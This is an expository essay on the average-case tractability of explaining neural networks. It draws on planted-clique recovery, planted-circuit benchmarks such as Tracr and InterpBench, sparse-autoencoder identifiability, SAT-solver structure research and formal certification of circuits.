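Even for linear programs, independent noise is a questionable model of real instances. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that typically less than 0.1% of the coefficients in a practical linear program are non-zero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero coefficients keeps the zeros, but a classic worst-case example still takes exponentially many steps under one standard version of the simplex method. Smoothed analysis also predicts that more noise makes problems easier, while software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

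Bach and colleagues' most relevant objection for neural networks is that real coefficients are related to one another. One constraint in PILOT4, a well-known test problem, has arbitrary-looking coefficients such as -15.79081 and -8.598819. If each of them changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution violates the constraint by 150% on average. They conclude that the coefficients are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys. Trained weights are related too, since the heavy tails in their spectra come from correlations between them.

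Bach and colleagues propose studying how people write and use an algorithm before choosing mathematical assumptions about it. They used this approach to prove that the simplex method runs in polynomial time when it has features that all good implementations share, such as rescaling the data and tolerating tiny violations of the constraints. The equivalent for explanation would be to study how circuit discovery tools work and which networks people use them on before choosing a model of noise.

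Randomness in training comes from the starting weights and the order of the examples. If an early random change makes the network worse, later steps can compensate, but nothing compensates for noise added after training. Two training runs can also end with very different weights but the same function, for instance if the same neurons appear in a different order, whereas independent noise that moved the weights equally far would probably ruin the network. The randomness in training still need not make explanation easier, because all networks that learn the same building's safety rule without error have the same smallest sufficient reasons.

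Trained networks do tolerate some changes to their weights. Developers routinely store the weights of large language models with 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16, usually with little loss of average performance. This tolerance does not make smoothed analysis more promising. If a network computes the same function after its weights change, its sufficient reasons are the same and just as hard to find. The camera network tolerates coarse rounding perfectly, because its hidden layer contains only the numbers -1, 0 and 1. Average performance is also a poor guide to whether an explanation survives rounding. A developer who finds a sufficient reason for a full-precision network can't assume that it still holds for the rounded version they deploy.

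## Can an explanation be hidden in a random network and provably recovered?

Smoothed analysis starts with a hard network and adds noise. To create a planted instance, researchers instead draw a random instance and insert a solution. Because they know the solution, they can prove which algorithms find it and check a tool's answer against it. If trained networks resembled random networks with a small mechanism planted inside, such proofs might also apply to them.

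### A clique in a random graph

The best-studied example is the planted clique problem, which Jerrum and Kučera posed independently. Draw a random graph with $n$ vertices in which each pair has an edge with probability 1/2, pick $k$ vertices at random, and join them all to one another. The task is to find those $k$ vertices from the graph alone.

Cliques of much more than $2\log_2 n$ vertices almost never arise by chance, so a planted clique above that size is almost certainly the largest, and searching all sets of vertices would find it. But that search takes far too long on large graphs, and every known efficient algorithm works only when the planted clique has roughly $\sqrt n$ vertices or more.

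The $\sqrt n$ comes from random variation in the number of neighbours. An ordinary vertex has about $n/2$ neighbours, with a typical variation of $\sqrt n/2$, and planting the clique gives each member about $k/2$ more. The members stand out if $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$, but random variation hides them if it is much smaller. Kučera observed that counting neighbours is enough to find the clique once $k$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

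In *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph* (1998), Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm using eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. The largest eigenvalue reflects only the graph's density. The planted clique produces a second eigenvalue near $k/2$, while the remaining eigenvalues are at most about $\sqrt n$. Their basic algorithm has two steps.

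1. Sort the vertices by the size of their entries in the second eigenvector, and keep the top $k$. If $k$ is at least $10\sqrt n$, at least 5/6 of these belong to the clique.
2. Return every vertex joined to at least 3/4 of the vertices kept. Clique members pass this test. A vertex outside the clique is joined to about half the clique and at most all of the remaining 1/6, so it falls short.

To find smaller cliques, Alon and his co-authors try every set of $s$ vertices and search among their common neighbours. If all $s$ vertices are in the clique, their common neighbours include the rest of the clique but only about one in $2^s$ of the other vertices, so the clique is relatively larger among them. Trying every set takes polynomial time for fixed $s$. The method therefore works for $k = \varepsilon\sqrt n$ with any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, though the running time grows quickly as $\varepsilon$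 shrinks.

Later algorithms find smaller cliques with much less computation. The algorithm in *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size √(N/e) in Nearly Linear Time* (Deshpande and Montanari, 2013) repeatedly updates its estimate of how likely each vertex is to be in the clique, using its estimates for the other vertices. The algorithms in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) add up signed counts of many small patterns of edges.

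| Size of the planted clique | With 10,000 vertices | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| $2\log_2 n$ | 27 | Trying every set of vertices |
| $0.332\sqrt n$ | 33 | Counting small patterns, about $n^{2.37}$ steps |
| $\sqrt{n/e} \approx 0.61\sqrt n$ | 61 | Exchanging estimates, about $n^2$ steps |
| $10\sqrt n$ | 1,000 | The basic eigenvector method, about $n^3$ steps |

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding planted cliques whose size $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. A widely believed conjecture is that none exists when $k$ is at most $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. As evidence, Kunisky and Mao cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail in this range. Cryptographic constructions can also make a planted structure infeasible to find without a secret key.

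### The camera network with a planted explanation

An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The vertices outside it form a vertex cover, because every edge has at least one end outside the set. Swapping edges and non-edges turns cliques into independent sets. With edge probability 1/2, the random graph has the same distribution after the swap, so all the sizes in the table also apply to independent sets. *How to hide a clique?* (2020) notes that the known algorithms extend to planted independent sets in sparser graphs.

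Suppose a building has 10,000 cameras, and each pair is joined by a corridor with probability 1/2, except that a planted set of $k$ cameras has no corridors within it. The vertex-cover network has about 25 million hidden units, one for each corridor. When all cameras work, the $10{,}000 - k$ cameras outside the planted set are a sufficient reason for the output, because every corridor would still be watched if the $k$ planted cameras broke. An algorithm can read the corridors off the weights, so finding this planted explanation is the same problem as finding the planted set.

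For $k = 500$, or $5\sqrt n$, recovery is easy. A planted camera has about 4,750 corridors and any other camera about 5,000, with a typical variation of 50. Keeping only the cameras with fewer than 4,875 corridors leaves about 497 planted cameras and 60 others. Within this group, a planted camera has corridors to about 30 cameras, while an ordinary one has corridors to well over 200. Discarding the cameras with many corridors inside the group leaves only planted ones. The few planted cameras lost in the first step can then be identified, because they are the only other cameras in the building with no corridor to any of these.

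Deshpande and Montanari's theorem covers $k = 5\sqrt n$ for all large $n$, so finding the smallest sufficient reason is tractable on average for these networks, although it is NP-complete for vertex-cover networks in general. This is one of the few cases in which the smallest explanation of a multi-layer network is provably easy to find under a specified model of typical instances.

With $k = 50$, a planted camera has about 4,975 corridors, which is below the average by only half the typical variation. About 3,000 ordinary cameras have fewer, so counting corridors no longer helps. Since 50 lies between 27 and 100, it is in the range people usually call hard. But the conjecture is about how $k$ grows with $n$, which a single graph does not determine. For 10,000 vertices, 50 is both $0.5\sqrt n$ and about $n^{0.425}$. Polynomial-time algorithms find the planted set if $k$ stays at $0.5\sqrt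 n$ as the graph grows, but the conjecture implies that none does if $k$ stays at $n^{0.425}$.

For this one building, guessing a single member may be enough. One guess in 200 is right. About 5,000 cameras have no corridor to a correctly guessed member, and 49 of them are planted. Since 49 is 0.69 times $\sqrt{5000}$, it is above the 0.61 that Deshpande and Montanari's theorem requires. But that theorem holds only for sufficiently large graphs, so it does not guarantee success here. Kunisky and Mao's theorem also holds only for sufficiently large graphs. It uses patterns with at most $\log n/(5\log\log n)$ vertices, which is less than one vertex for $n = 10{,}000$.

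### What counts as finding it?

Without planting, the largest independent set in a random graph of this size has about 21 vertices, so the smallest sufficient reason has about 9,979 features. Planting 50 cameras shortens it to 9,950, and planting 500 shortens it to 9,500. Simply dropping cameras one at a time usually removes only about 13, which leaves an explanation of 9,987 features. That is 0.4% longer than the best one when $k = 50$ and 5% longer when $k = 500$. Even the useless explanation that lists all 10,000 features is only slightly more than 5% too long when $k = 500$.

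An algorithm judged by length would therefore seem to do well without finding anything. The simple procedure does poorly if judged by the number of cameras it shows to be unnecessary, since it finds 13 where 50 or 500 were possible. Anyone stating a recovery theorem has to specify which standard it uses. The strictest standard is to return exactly the planted set. Detection is weaker and only requires telling whether a graph contains a planted set. For explanation, detection would mean knowing that an unusually short sufficient reason exists without being able to state it.

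If a search returns 500 cameras, anyone can check the corridors to confirm that they form an independent set, and chance would almost never produce one so large. If the search fails, the building may have no such set, or the algorithm may have missed it. Alon and colleagues mention Michael Saks's question of whether somebody with unlimited computing power could convince an efficient checker that a graph has no planted clique. For $k$ of order $\sqrt n$ the checker can find out alone, but they knew of no way to convince it for smaller cliques. So even if real networks fitted a planted model, a user could confirm a short explanation more easily than rule one out.

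### Networks compiled from known programs

Interpretability researchers rarely know how a trained network works, so they test their tools on networks they build with known mechanisms planted in them.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. It marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, then averages the marks. In the compiled network, one layer does the marking, another does the averaging, and the other two do nothing.

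Here the program is the planted structure, and no noise hides it. Each of the program's variables has its own dimensions in the network's internal state, and most of the weights are 0. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and his co-authors trained a projection that compressed the internal state into fewer dimensions, keeping the other weights fixed and penalising any departure from the original layer outputs. The letter-counting network then worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

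The same compression did not preserve a sorting program. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones (1 means the same direction). It apparently stored each item's target position as a single number, whereas the program used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program was therefore no longer a reliable reference for checking explanations of the network, even though the training was designed to preserve it. Lindner and colleagues recommend tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for interpretability tools.

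### Planting a circuit by training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, each to contain a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 carry out programs from the compiler, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network, picking attention heads at random within the right layer.

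Besides rewarding correct outputs, the training used swaps. While the network processed one input, each swap replaced one component's activity with its activity on a second input. If the component belongs to the planted circuit, the output should match what the program gives when the corresponding variable is swapped. Otherwise, the output should stay the same. Earlier work had swapped only components in the intended circuit, and Gupta and his co-authors found that components outside it then still influenced the output.

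The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights do. But training has made the rest of the network irrelevant to the task, so it is not random noise. Some components outside the circuit still affected the output when the researchers set their activity to 0 instead of swapping it. This might mean that the planted circuits are not quite the true ones, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

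Recovery on these networks has been measured but not proved. Gupta and his co-authors scored five circuit discovery tools on 16 of the networks by how well each tool ranked the planted connections above the others. The method of Conmy and colleagues, which removes connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. A randomly chosen score for Conmy's method is higher than one for subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two.

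A simple gradient-based tool did poorly, while a refined version did about as well as Conmy's method. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the networks to a perfect score left them with very small gradients, which would put some tools at a disadvantage. If so, the tools' ranking depends partly on how the circuits were planted. Each network also runs only one small algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once.

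### Sparse features

The planted models with the most developed recovery theory describe a network's activity instead of its weights. They assume that an activity vector with $N$ entries has the form $x = Dz$. The matrix $D$, called the dictionary, has the directions of $K$ features as its columns, and the vector $z$ gives how active each feature is. At most $k$ features are active at once, but there may be far more features than dimensions, which is the main obstacle to recovery. The dictionary and the vectors $z$ are the planted structure, and any part of $x$ they don't explain is noise.

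Suppose first that $D$ is known. Candès and colleagues proved in 2005 that $x$ then determines $z$ if the dictionary has the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some small $\delta$ and every $z$ with few enough non-zero entries. This means that any small group of features points in nearly perpendicular directions. The property is hard to check, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has more than $10^{99}$ groups of 32. Researchers have also proved recovery theorems for some cases in which the dictionary is unknown.

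Newer theorems concern sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find both $D$ and $z$. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they recover the true features in full, with a unique solution, when the features are so sparse that almost every input has only one active feature. When several are active, features can shrink or vanish in the reconstruction. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about the data, any other decomposition of the data essentially gives back the original features.

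Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to a condition that researchers can check. They require the restricted isometry property only for combinations of features that occur together or in pairs of inputs, which is easy to measure on a trained autoencoder. They report that dictionaries learned in practice meet this weaker condition. If the reconstruction is also accurate and the features occur in varied enough combinations, two independently trained autoencoders must find nearly the same features and the same activity lists. Without some such condition, even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough, since they construct one for which two encoders reconstruct the data equally well but disagree about which features are active.

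Agreement between training runs is necessary for finding the true features, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. These theorems also apply to ideal solutions, and trained autoencoders can fall well short of those. On artificial data with known features, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that at most 3.6% of the true features in any run had a close match among the learned ones (a cosine similarity above 0.95). Korznikov and colleagues also found low recovery rates on artificial data. The 2026 paper presents its result as a gap between what is recoverable in theory and what current tools recover, since other methods might do better.

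### How trained networks differ from planted ones

Gradient descent builds a trained network's mechanism gradually, from the same weights that make up everything else in the network, rather than planting it. To use a planted model anyway, researchers would have to choose a distribution over mechanisms and decide how their size grows with the network. In the planted clique problem, a set of 50 vertices among 10,000 can belong to an easy sequence of problems or to one that is probably hard, depending on how the size of the set grows with the graph.

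The recovery proofs also require the rest of the instance to be independent of what was planted. Suppose the architect of the building with 500 planted cameras had given each of them 250 extra corridors to ordinary cameras. All cameras would then have about 5,000 corridors, so counting corridors would no longer identify the planted ones, though other algorithms might still work. In a trained network, all the components have adapted to the same data. Some may duplicate part of a mechanism, compensate for its errors or use its results for another task.

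A sufficient circuit has to reproduce the output of the whole network, which random weights outside the circuit help determine. Noise strong enough to hide a planted circuit may therefore also change the network's behaviour, so that the circuit no longer explains it. This problem doesn't arise for a planted clique, which remains a clique whatever edges surround it. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem in networks by training the other components not to matter.

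### More than one right answer

A planted clique with well over $2\log_2 n$ vertices is almost certainly the only clique of its size, so it makes sense to speak of recovering it. Explanations of trained networks may not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

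They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that together computed XOR and matched the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might run. They found 159 places that passed every swap test, with some for each algorithm.

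One reason for such large numbers is that the same activity can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs and its activity is their sum. Counting any activity above 0.5 as "on" makes the neuron an OR gate, while counting only activity above 1.5 makes it an AND gate. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activity exactly.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm could be located in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both counts, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Combining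 any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

These counts include circuits that contain smaller ones, so requiring the smallest circuit would remove many of them. But Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their networks were tiny and learned toy tasks, and larger ones may behave differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits in language models could share an underlying computation, whereas some explanations of the XOR network involve different algorithms.

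Having several right answers does not by itself make explanation harder, since the definition of average-case tractability accepts any correct explanation, and a search may succeed sooner when there are more of them. But it makes planted tests harder to interpret, because a tool loses points for returning a valid circuit other than the planted one. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. For people who do need one, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

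## How has research on satisfiability solvers dealt with the same problem?

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. It is the best-known NP-complete problem, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with tens of millions of variables, mostly from checking hardware and software. For more than 25 years, researchers have looked for a description of these "industrial" formulas that holds in practice and implies that solvers will be fast. They haven't found one that covers most industrial formulas, but they have tested several candidates on thousands of real formulas. Nobody has done similar tests for models of trained networks.

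### Turning an explanation problem into a formula

Some explanation problems can be translated into SAT. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of bounded size on a given input is NP-complete, so an algorithm can translate this problem into a formula in polynomial time. One variable per neuron represents whether the circuit keeps that neuron, other variables represent the binary digits of the neurons' activity, and clauses enforce the arithmetic. The formula has a solution only if such a circuit exists, and any solution describes one. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) presents a similar translation for an NP-complete explanation problem about decision trees.

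The row of four cameras from the first section gives a small example. Let $s_i$ be true if the explanation includes camera $i$. Each corridor needs a camera from the explanation at one end, so the formula contains the clauses

$$(s_1 \lor s_2) \land (s_2 \lor s_3) \land (s_3 \lor s_4).$$

We can test whether one camera is enough by adding the clause $(\lnot s_i \lor \lnot s_j)$ for every pair of cameras, which forbids choosing two. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which could handle this formula as follows.

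1. Guess that $s_3$ is true. The pair clauses then force $s_1$ and $s_2$ to be false, which violates $(s_1 \lor s_2)$.
2. Record the reason for the failure as a new clause, $\lnot s_3$.
3. With $s_3$ false, $(s_3 \lor s_4)$ forces $s_4$ to be true. This again makes $s_1$ and $s_2$ false and violates $(s_1 \lor s_2)$.
4. No guesses remain to be changed, so the formula has no solution, and an explanation needs at least two cameras.

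Every clause the solver learns follows from earlier ones by resolution, a rule that infers $(w \lor u)$ from $(v \lor w)$ and $(\lnot v \lor u)$. A run that finds no solution therefore contains a resolution proof that none exists. If the shortest such proof is exponentially long, every CDCL solver needs exponential time, however well it guesses.

### Why random formulas were a poor model

Early work used uniform random formulas, which Daniely and Vardi's hardness proof also relies on. With three variables per clause, such a formula almost always has a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never has one above that. In the early 1990s, Cheeseman et al. and Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found that solvers were slowest near this threshold.

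Industrial formulas have no such clear threshold, and formulas with the same number of clauses per variable can be easy or hard. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas without a solution almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. Uniform random formulas are therefore hard for CDCL solvers even on average, although these solvers succeed on much larger industrial formulas. By analogy, even a proof that networks with random weights are hard to explain would be weak evidence about whether trained networks are.

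### Backdoors, treewidth and uneven variables

Williams, Gomes and Selman suggested in 2003 that formulas from real problems have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, leaves the formula simple enough to solve without further search. A solver given a backdoor of 20 variables needs to try only about a million combinations of values.

A formula's treewidth measures how far its graph is from being a tree. The graph has one vertex per variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. Some algorithms solve SAT in time that grows linearly with the formula's length but exponentially with its treewidth.

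A third idea came from observing that a few variables in industrial formulas appear in very many clauses, with the number of clauses per variable roughly following a power law. Scale-free models, such as those in *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017), generate random formulas with this feature.

Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, and Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review the evidence on these properties:

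| Property | Do real formulas have it? | Does it predict solving time? | Does it give an efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small backdoor | Some do, but many have large ones | Weakly | Yes, if the backdoor is small enough |
| Small treewidth | Often not | Poorly | Yes, but a different one from CDCL |
| Power-law variables | Yes | Not by itself | No, some random formulas of this type need very long proofs |

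Backdoors are also hard to check for, because even estimating the size of the smallest one takes a great deal of computation.

Li and colleagues call a property "rigorous" if it supports a proof about running time, and "correlative" if real formulas have it and it correlates with solving time. Rigorous properties are useful in the first section's sense, and correlative ones are realistic. They know of no property that is both strongly rigorous and strongly correlative for a large share of industrial formulas.

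### Communities of variables

Community structure seemed more realistic than any of these. A formula has it if its variables fall into groups that share many clauses within each group and few between groups. The usual measure is modularity,

$$Q = \sum_{C} \left[\frac{e_C}{m} - \left(\frac{d_C}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

for the best division of the graph into communities $C$. Here $m$ is the number of edges, $e_C$ the number inside community $C$, and $d_C$ the number of edge ends at its vertices. The second term is roughly the share of edges that would be inside the community by chance. Ten equal communities with no edges between them have a modularity of 0.9.

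*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that modularity is high in industrial formulas and very low in random ones, and that efficient algorithms can compute it. Modularity also correlates with the running time of CDCL solvers, though *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) describes the correlation as moderate. Community structure was therefore realistic and checkable, but researchers still had to show that it made formulas easy to solve.

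*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that formulas with strong community structure can still be hard to solve. The proof starts with any hard formula and adds a new variable $x$ and the clause $(x \lor y \lor z)$ for every pair of old variables $y$ and $z$. Every variable now shares a clause with every other, but the formula is as hard as before, because setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses. The proof then makes 100 copies with separate variables. Each copy is a community with no links to the others, which gives a modularity of 0.99, and solving the copies still means solving the original formula. The section on trained weights uses a similar construction when it places the camera network beside a large ordinary network.

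Industry may never produce such formulas, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas from a model that Giráldez-Cru and Levy had designed to resemble industrial ones. The model divides $n$ variables into $c$ equal communities. Each clause draws its variables from one community with probability $p$ and from several otherwise. The expected modularity is at least $p - 1/c$, so it is high when $p$ is close to 1 and there are many communities.

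Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than about $n^{1/10}$, formulas from this model with no solution almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. They showed that one can also generate a formula from the model by drawing a much larger uniform random formula and keeping only some of its clauses. The known proof that random formulas are hard relies on their being sparse, meaning that no small set of variables contains too many clauses. Removing clauses cannot make a formula less sparse, so the same proof works for the community model.

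The theorem doesn't cover formulas with very many small communities. If each community has only about $\log n$ variables, one of them will probably have no solution by itself, and a short proof of that shows that the whole formula has none. In experiments with a standard solver, community size affected solving time much more than total size did. With about 270 variables per community, the solver took only about three times as long on formulas with 165,000 variables as on formulas with 3,000.

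Mull and colleagues also point out that structure can matter in practice without making a problem tractable in theory. For example, structure might lower the running time from $2^{n^{1/2}}$ to $2^{n^{1/4}}$ steps. Both are exponential by their definition, but for $n = 10{,}000$ the first is $2^{100}$ steps, which is infeasible, and the second is $2^{10}$, which takes a computer almost no time. Similarly, explanation could be provably intractable as networks grow, yet easy for every network of practical interest.

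### Communities inside communities

Li and colleagues tried to rule out the hard cases by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones until no further division improves the modularity. If the final communities are very small, a hard random formula can no longer fit inside one.

Researchers described 10,869 formulas from five sources with 49 numbers, such as the size of the final communities and the number of edges between communities at each level. A statistical model identified a formula's source from these numbers with over 99% accuracy. A second model, trained on 1,880 formulas that the solver finished within 5,000 seconds but not at once, accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time. For formulas based on cryptography, it accounted for only 48%.

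A property can predict difficulty without causing it, so Li and colleagues also generated artificial formulas in which they could change one property at a time. Increasing the size of each final community from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

Li and colleagues' theoretical results are weaker. Most proofs that a formula needs a long resolution proof use expanders, which are graphs that cannot be split into two large parts by cutting a few edges. Li and colleagues proved that the graph contains no large expander if the divisions cut few enough edges at every level and there are not too many levels. This blocks the usual way of proving a formula hard, but it doesn't prove that the formula is easy. They could still construct hard formulas with most of the desired properties, and found it somewhat reassuring that these were contrived. That is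 weak evidence, since the known examples may be contrived only because nobody has found a natural one yet.

### Properties of the solver's reasoning

While the properties above describe only the formula, Singh and colleagues describe how a solver might reason through it, using summaries called interpolants. If two parts $A$ and $B$ of a formula contradict each other, an interpolant is a statement that follows from $A$, contradicts $B$ and uses only variables that appear in both. In the camera example, the clauses that mention camera 1 or 2 imply that $s_3$ and $s_4$ are both false. This summary contradicts $(s_3 \lor s_4)$, so a solver that has derived it can finish without returning to cameras 1 and 2.

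A proofdoor is a division of the formula into a sequence of chunks, with a summary passed from each chunk to the next. Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with $n$ variables then has a resolution proof of size

$$O\left(n\,3^{w+s}\,k\,c\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of chunks, $c$ the largest number of clauses in a summary, $w$ a measure of the chunks' complexity related to treewidth, and $s$ the number of clauses from the previous summary needed to derive each new one. The size is polynomial if $w$ and $s$ grow no faster than $\log n$, and $k$ and $c$ no faster than $n$. They call such a proofdoor small.

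They also proved that one practical type of formula, which checks that a circuit for adding floating-point numbers gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, has small proofdoors. The chunks follow the stages of the addition, and each summary records that the two copies of the circuit agree so far. The size of the summaries depends on where the formula is divided. For some other arithmetic formulas, a badly placed cut forces a summary of at least $2^n$ clauses for $n$-bit numbers, even though a different division gives short proofs.

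A short proof helps only if a solver can find it, and the theorem applies to an idealised solver that always makes the right guesses. Computing the best proofdoor is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether it has polynomial-size proofs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on 766 families of formulas from hardware verification. The formulas in each family encode whether one circuit can first reach a faulty state after $K$ steps, for $K$ from 1 to 100. They classified each family by the curve that best fitted the growth in solving time. Growth was linear for 333 families, polynomial for 268 and exponential for 148, with 17 unclassified. With a simpler solver that does not learn clauses, growth was exponential for 236 families.

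The linear and exponential families had similar modularity and similar numbers of clauses per variable, so neither property explains why CDCL takes exponential time on only some families. Treewidth doesn't explain this either. Each step of a circuit connects only to the next, so treewidth-based algorithms would take time linear in $K$ on every family.

Small proofdoors separated the two groups better. In the linear families for which Zhang and colleagues could compute them, these summaries usually stayed small, and in the exponential ones they usually grew exponentially. The evidence that solvers derive the summaries step by step is less clear. For one type of summary, the solver did so in 102 of the 133 linear families with a result, but in only 7 of 18 exponential ones. For another type, the proportions hardly differed, at 41 of 48 and 3 of 4. Most tests on exponential families ran out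 of time, and Zhang and colleagues could examine only a few of the many possible summaries.

In another experiment, they shuffled the order of the clauses and variables in linear formulas, and solving took about eight times as long on average. Shuffling doesn't change the graph of variables, so no property of that graph can explain the slowdown. Similarly, a description of a network may not be enough to predict whether a particular explanation tool will be fast.

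### How far does the precedent carry over?

SAT researchers could rule out so many candidates because they had shared collections of real formulas, including those from an annual solver competition. They also agree on what counts as a correct answer. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula, and when there is no solution, a solver can output a proof for another program to check. Families such as those of Zhang and colleagues also contain a definite formula for every size $K$, whereas a training recipe doesn't determine a definite network for every size.

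Real networks can be translated into formulas, but the formulas are very large. Adding two eight-bit numbers takes about a hundred clauses, so a network with a million weights and at least one addition per weight would need more than a hundred million clauses. The network's layers would be natural chunks for a proofdoor, and each summary would describe the activity that circuits of a given size can produce at that layer. We don't yet know whether training keeps these summaries small.

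Researchers also disagree about what a good circuit is. One influential set of criteria, from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2, requires a circuit to be faithful to the model's behaviour, complete and minimal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that under the formal versions of these criteria, removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete. It also found circuits that meet all three criteria but contain smaller circuits that meet them too. A solver can only search for circuits that satisfy the definition written into its formula, so a fast solver wouldn't settle which definition to use.

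## Can explanations be guaranteed without a distribution?

People who use a SAT solver can check its answer, so they don't need to know whether their formula is typical. Some researchers want similar guarantees for explanations, so they prove that an explanation is correct for one particular network, restrict themselves to models that are easier to explain, or change training to produce such models. Learning theorists have added the approach of testing an algorithm's assumptions before relying on its output.

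### Certifying one circuit at a time

A circuit found on a sample of inputs may stop matching the network when those inputs change slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably match the network throughout a region $Z$. The region contains every image whose pixels all lie within $\epsilon$ of those in one of a few chosen images. Let $f_G$ be the network's output, such as its score for the correct class, and $f_C$ the circuit's output when all components outside the circuit are set to 0. The requirement is

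$$|f_G(z) - f_C(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

The region contains infinitely many images, so testing them one at a time can't establish this. Hadad and colleagues instead place a copy of the circuit beside the network, connect both to the same input, and pass the combined network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about every input in a region. Their verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the neurons' activity across the region and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose. The search removes components one at a time, like the method of Conmy and colleagues, but it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the network.

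They compared this with the same search using ordinary checks on the chosen images. The components were neurons in one network and filters in the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Components in the network | Average size, uncertified | Uncertified circuits that match throughout the region | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
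|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The uncertified search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits are only slightly larger, and all of them match throughout the region by construction.

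However, the regions are very small. Each circuit covers three images and their immediate surroundings, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ for the digits. When Hadad and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to include almost the whole network, an average of 28.75 of its 31 neurons.

A certified circuit also may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a network has three components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and outputs their XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing one copy breaks the circuit but removing both does not, so a search that removes one component at a time can stop at three components even though one is enough.

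Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a stricter test, in which the components outside the circuit may take any values they would have on inputs from a region at least as large as $Z$. The proof requires that whenever two groups of components can each show some pattern of activity, they can show both patterns together. If this condition is taken literally, no network whose later layers respond to its earlier ones meets it, because the earlier layers' activity determines that of the later ones. The result is therefore best seen as describing an idealised case. The certificates that a circuit matches the network do not depend on this result.

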